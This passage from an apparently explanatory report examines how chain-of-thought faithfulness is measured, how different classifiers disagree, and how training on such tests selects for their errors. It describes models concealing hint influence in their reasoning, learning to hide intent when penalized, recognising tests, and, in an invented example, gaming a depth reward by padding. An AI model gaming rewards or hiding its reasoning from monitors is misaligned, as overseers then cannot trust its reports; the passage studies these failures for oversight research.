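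Repeating training with different random seeds rules out luck as the explanation for a gain, but it doesn't rule out gaming, since a reliable exploit will appear in every run. A single run without an exploit doesn't show that the reward is safe either, because the model may learn one under another seed.

### The same reasoning with three faithfulness rates

Hint tests need a person or program to decide whether a chain admits the hint's influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined how much that decision matters. Twelve open models, with 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered 498 questions with and without five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the hinted one. Three classifiers then each judged all the chains from those cases.

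- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an admission in 74.4%.
- The same list, with three language models voting on the chains it missed, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The gap between the two methods is much larger for some types of hint than it is overall. In the 2,034 cases where the hint appealed to someone's opinion, the voting method found an admission 97.3% of the time and Claude 53.9%. Only the voting method found one in 883 of these cases, and only Claude did in 2. For hints about the grader, the rates were close, at 80.6% and 77.7%, but the two methods still disagreed on 19% of the individual chains.

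A typical dispute concerns a chain that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, announces a careful analysis and "also" arrives at B. The patterns count the mention. Claude sees a claim of independent reasoning and doesn't count it. Young considers both readings defensible, and there are no human labels to settle the matter. For faithfulness as defined here, Claude's reading seems closer. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so a chain that presents the professor's view as a coincidence is probably misleading. (Only probably, since a small change to a prompt can sometimes change an answer by itself.)

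Even when a study uses one classifier throughout, the choice of classifier can change which model looks more faithful. Qwen3.5-27B is more faithful than OLMo-3.1-32B by the voting method (98.9% to 71.9%) but less faithful by Claude's judgment (68.3% to 81.0%). The ranking of two versions of one model could reverse in the same way if training taught the later version to mention hints in passing. A disclosure gain is convincing if it appears under both a lenient and a strict classifier. Comparing rates between papers is also unsafe. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's test and 74.8% or 94.8% of the time in Young's, although the prompts and model versions differed too.

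Tests that don't involve reading the reasoning text also produce errors. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity ranked two models in the wrong order. Another of their measures varied with the model's certainty in its answer, which can hide how much the model relies on a shortcut.

### When a test becomes a reward

Every test misclassifies some chains of thought, and training on a test selects for the errors that raise the score. Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 chains are faithful, and a test passes 90% of the faithful ones and 10% of the others. It passes 270 faithful chains and 70 unfaithful ones. If the model is then trained on the test until every chain passes, and the proportion of faithful chains among those that pass stays the same, the pass rate rises from 34% to 100%, while the share of faithful chains rises from 30% to 79%.

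The model has improved a good deal in this example. But the test can no longer identify the remaining 21% of chains, since they all pass, and the team couldn't tell from the score if that share grew. It may well grow, because the unfaithful way of passing is often easier to learn on hard questions. Wang and colleagues expect TRACE to have the same problem. They think that if training penalized high TRACE scores, models would learn to cheat in ways that appear only once the chain is complete. They haven't tested this, but it would resemble OpenAI's finding that models penalized for what they write can learn to hide their intent.

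The usual remedy is to keep several tests out of the reward. There is no particular reason why a solution that exploits one test's mistakes would also exploit another's, so the tests left out can still expose it. This works only to the extent that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. Causal importance and TRACE both rely on interrupting the model, so training on causal importance would probably distort TRACE's results. A human audit of the steps would be largely unaffected.

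A test battery also becomes less reliable if a team uses it to choose between runs. Among 20 equally good runs, the highest scorer will on average land almost two standard deviations above the mean by luck alone, and choosing it also favours any run that happens to fool the tests. The team can avoid this by holding back one test and using it only once, at the end. A model that recognizes when it is being tested is harder to deal with, because it may behave well on every test, including the one held back.

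### Two invented runs

In this invented example, two teams start from different models and add the same reward for depth, which counts reasoning steps up to a limit. Both depth scores double. Each team also trains an outcome-only control, and for simplicity the two controls give identical figures. All figures are averages over three seeds, which differ by no more than 2 points.

| | Control | Run A | Run B |
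|---|---|---|---|
| Depth score | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on new questions | 55% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy when training used shuffled depth scores | – | 56% | 60% |
| Right answers with a false step, in a blind expert audit | 30% | 18% | 31% |
| Answers that change when the chain is cut halfway | 40% | 58% | 15% |
| Followed hints that the chain discloses, for unfamiliar hints | 21% | 22% | 20% |

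Both runs look successful if only accuracy is measured. In Run A, the placebo barely helps, so most of the gain depends on rewarding actual depth. The steps contain fewer errors and the second half of the chain matters more to the answer, so the reasoning improved in both correctness and dependence. Disclosure didn't change, so the chains are no more useful for finding hidden influences than before.

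Run B gained almost as much accuracy, but so did its placebo, so the content of the depth reward explains very little of the gain. Errors are as common as before, and 85% of answers stay the same without the second half of the chain. The model gamed the depth reward by padding. It may still use its reasoning, because all the useful steps could be in the first half. The team would need to cut the chain earlier to find out.

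### Which tests the main studies ran

Published experiments have rarely included as many as five such tests. In the table, "passed" means the model did better than a comparable model without the added reward or changed update, and a dash means no known result. The table has no column for shuffled step scores because none of these studies is known to have tried them.

| Study and method | Accuracy | Audit of steps | Dependence on the chain | Unfamiliar hints | Other tests |
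|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Min and colleagues, length reward | failed | – | – | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues, summed step scores | failed | – | – | – | – |
| Gao and colleagues, Clip and Delta | passed | – | – | – | – |
| Tiwari and colleagues, grader only | failed, with no outcome-only run | – | – | – | failed rephrasing |
| Cheng and colleagues, worst step plus some answers | passed | – | – | – | – |
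| Fan and colleagues, gated reasoning score | passed | – | – | – | – |
| Ye and colleagues, grader as filter | passed | slightly better, judged by Claude | – | – | – |
| Mang and colleagues, rubrics | passed | unclear from human labels | – | – | – |
| *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, steps only | passed | worse, but possibly by chance | – | – | – |
| Shao, Luo and colleagues, grader for proofs | no comparison run | high marks from experts | – | – | – |
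| Yu and colleagues, sufficiency reward | about equal | – | passed | – | passed stricter sufficiency; no extra seeds |
| Yu and colleagues, causal importance reward | about equal | – | rewarded, so not a test | – | passed sufficiency; three extra seeds |
| Hase and Potts, simulator with rewriting | – | – | – | passed, but weak for cues against an option | – |
| Jia and colleagues, learning only from the chain | about equal on ordinary mathematics | – | passed on arithmetic | passed | no gain on hidden code tests |
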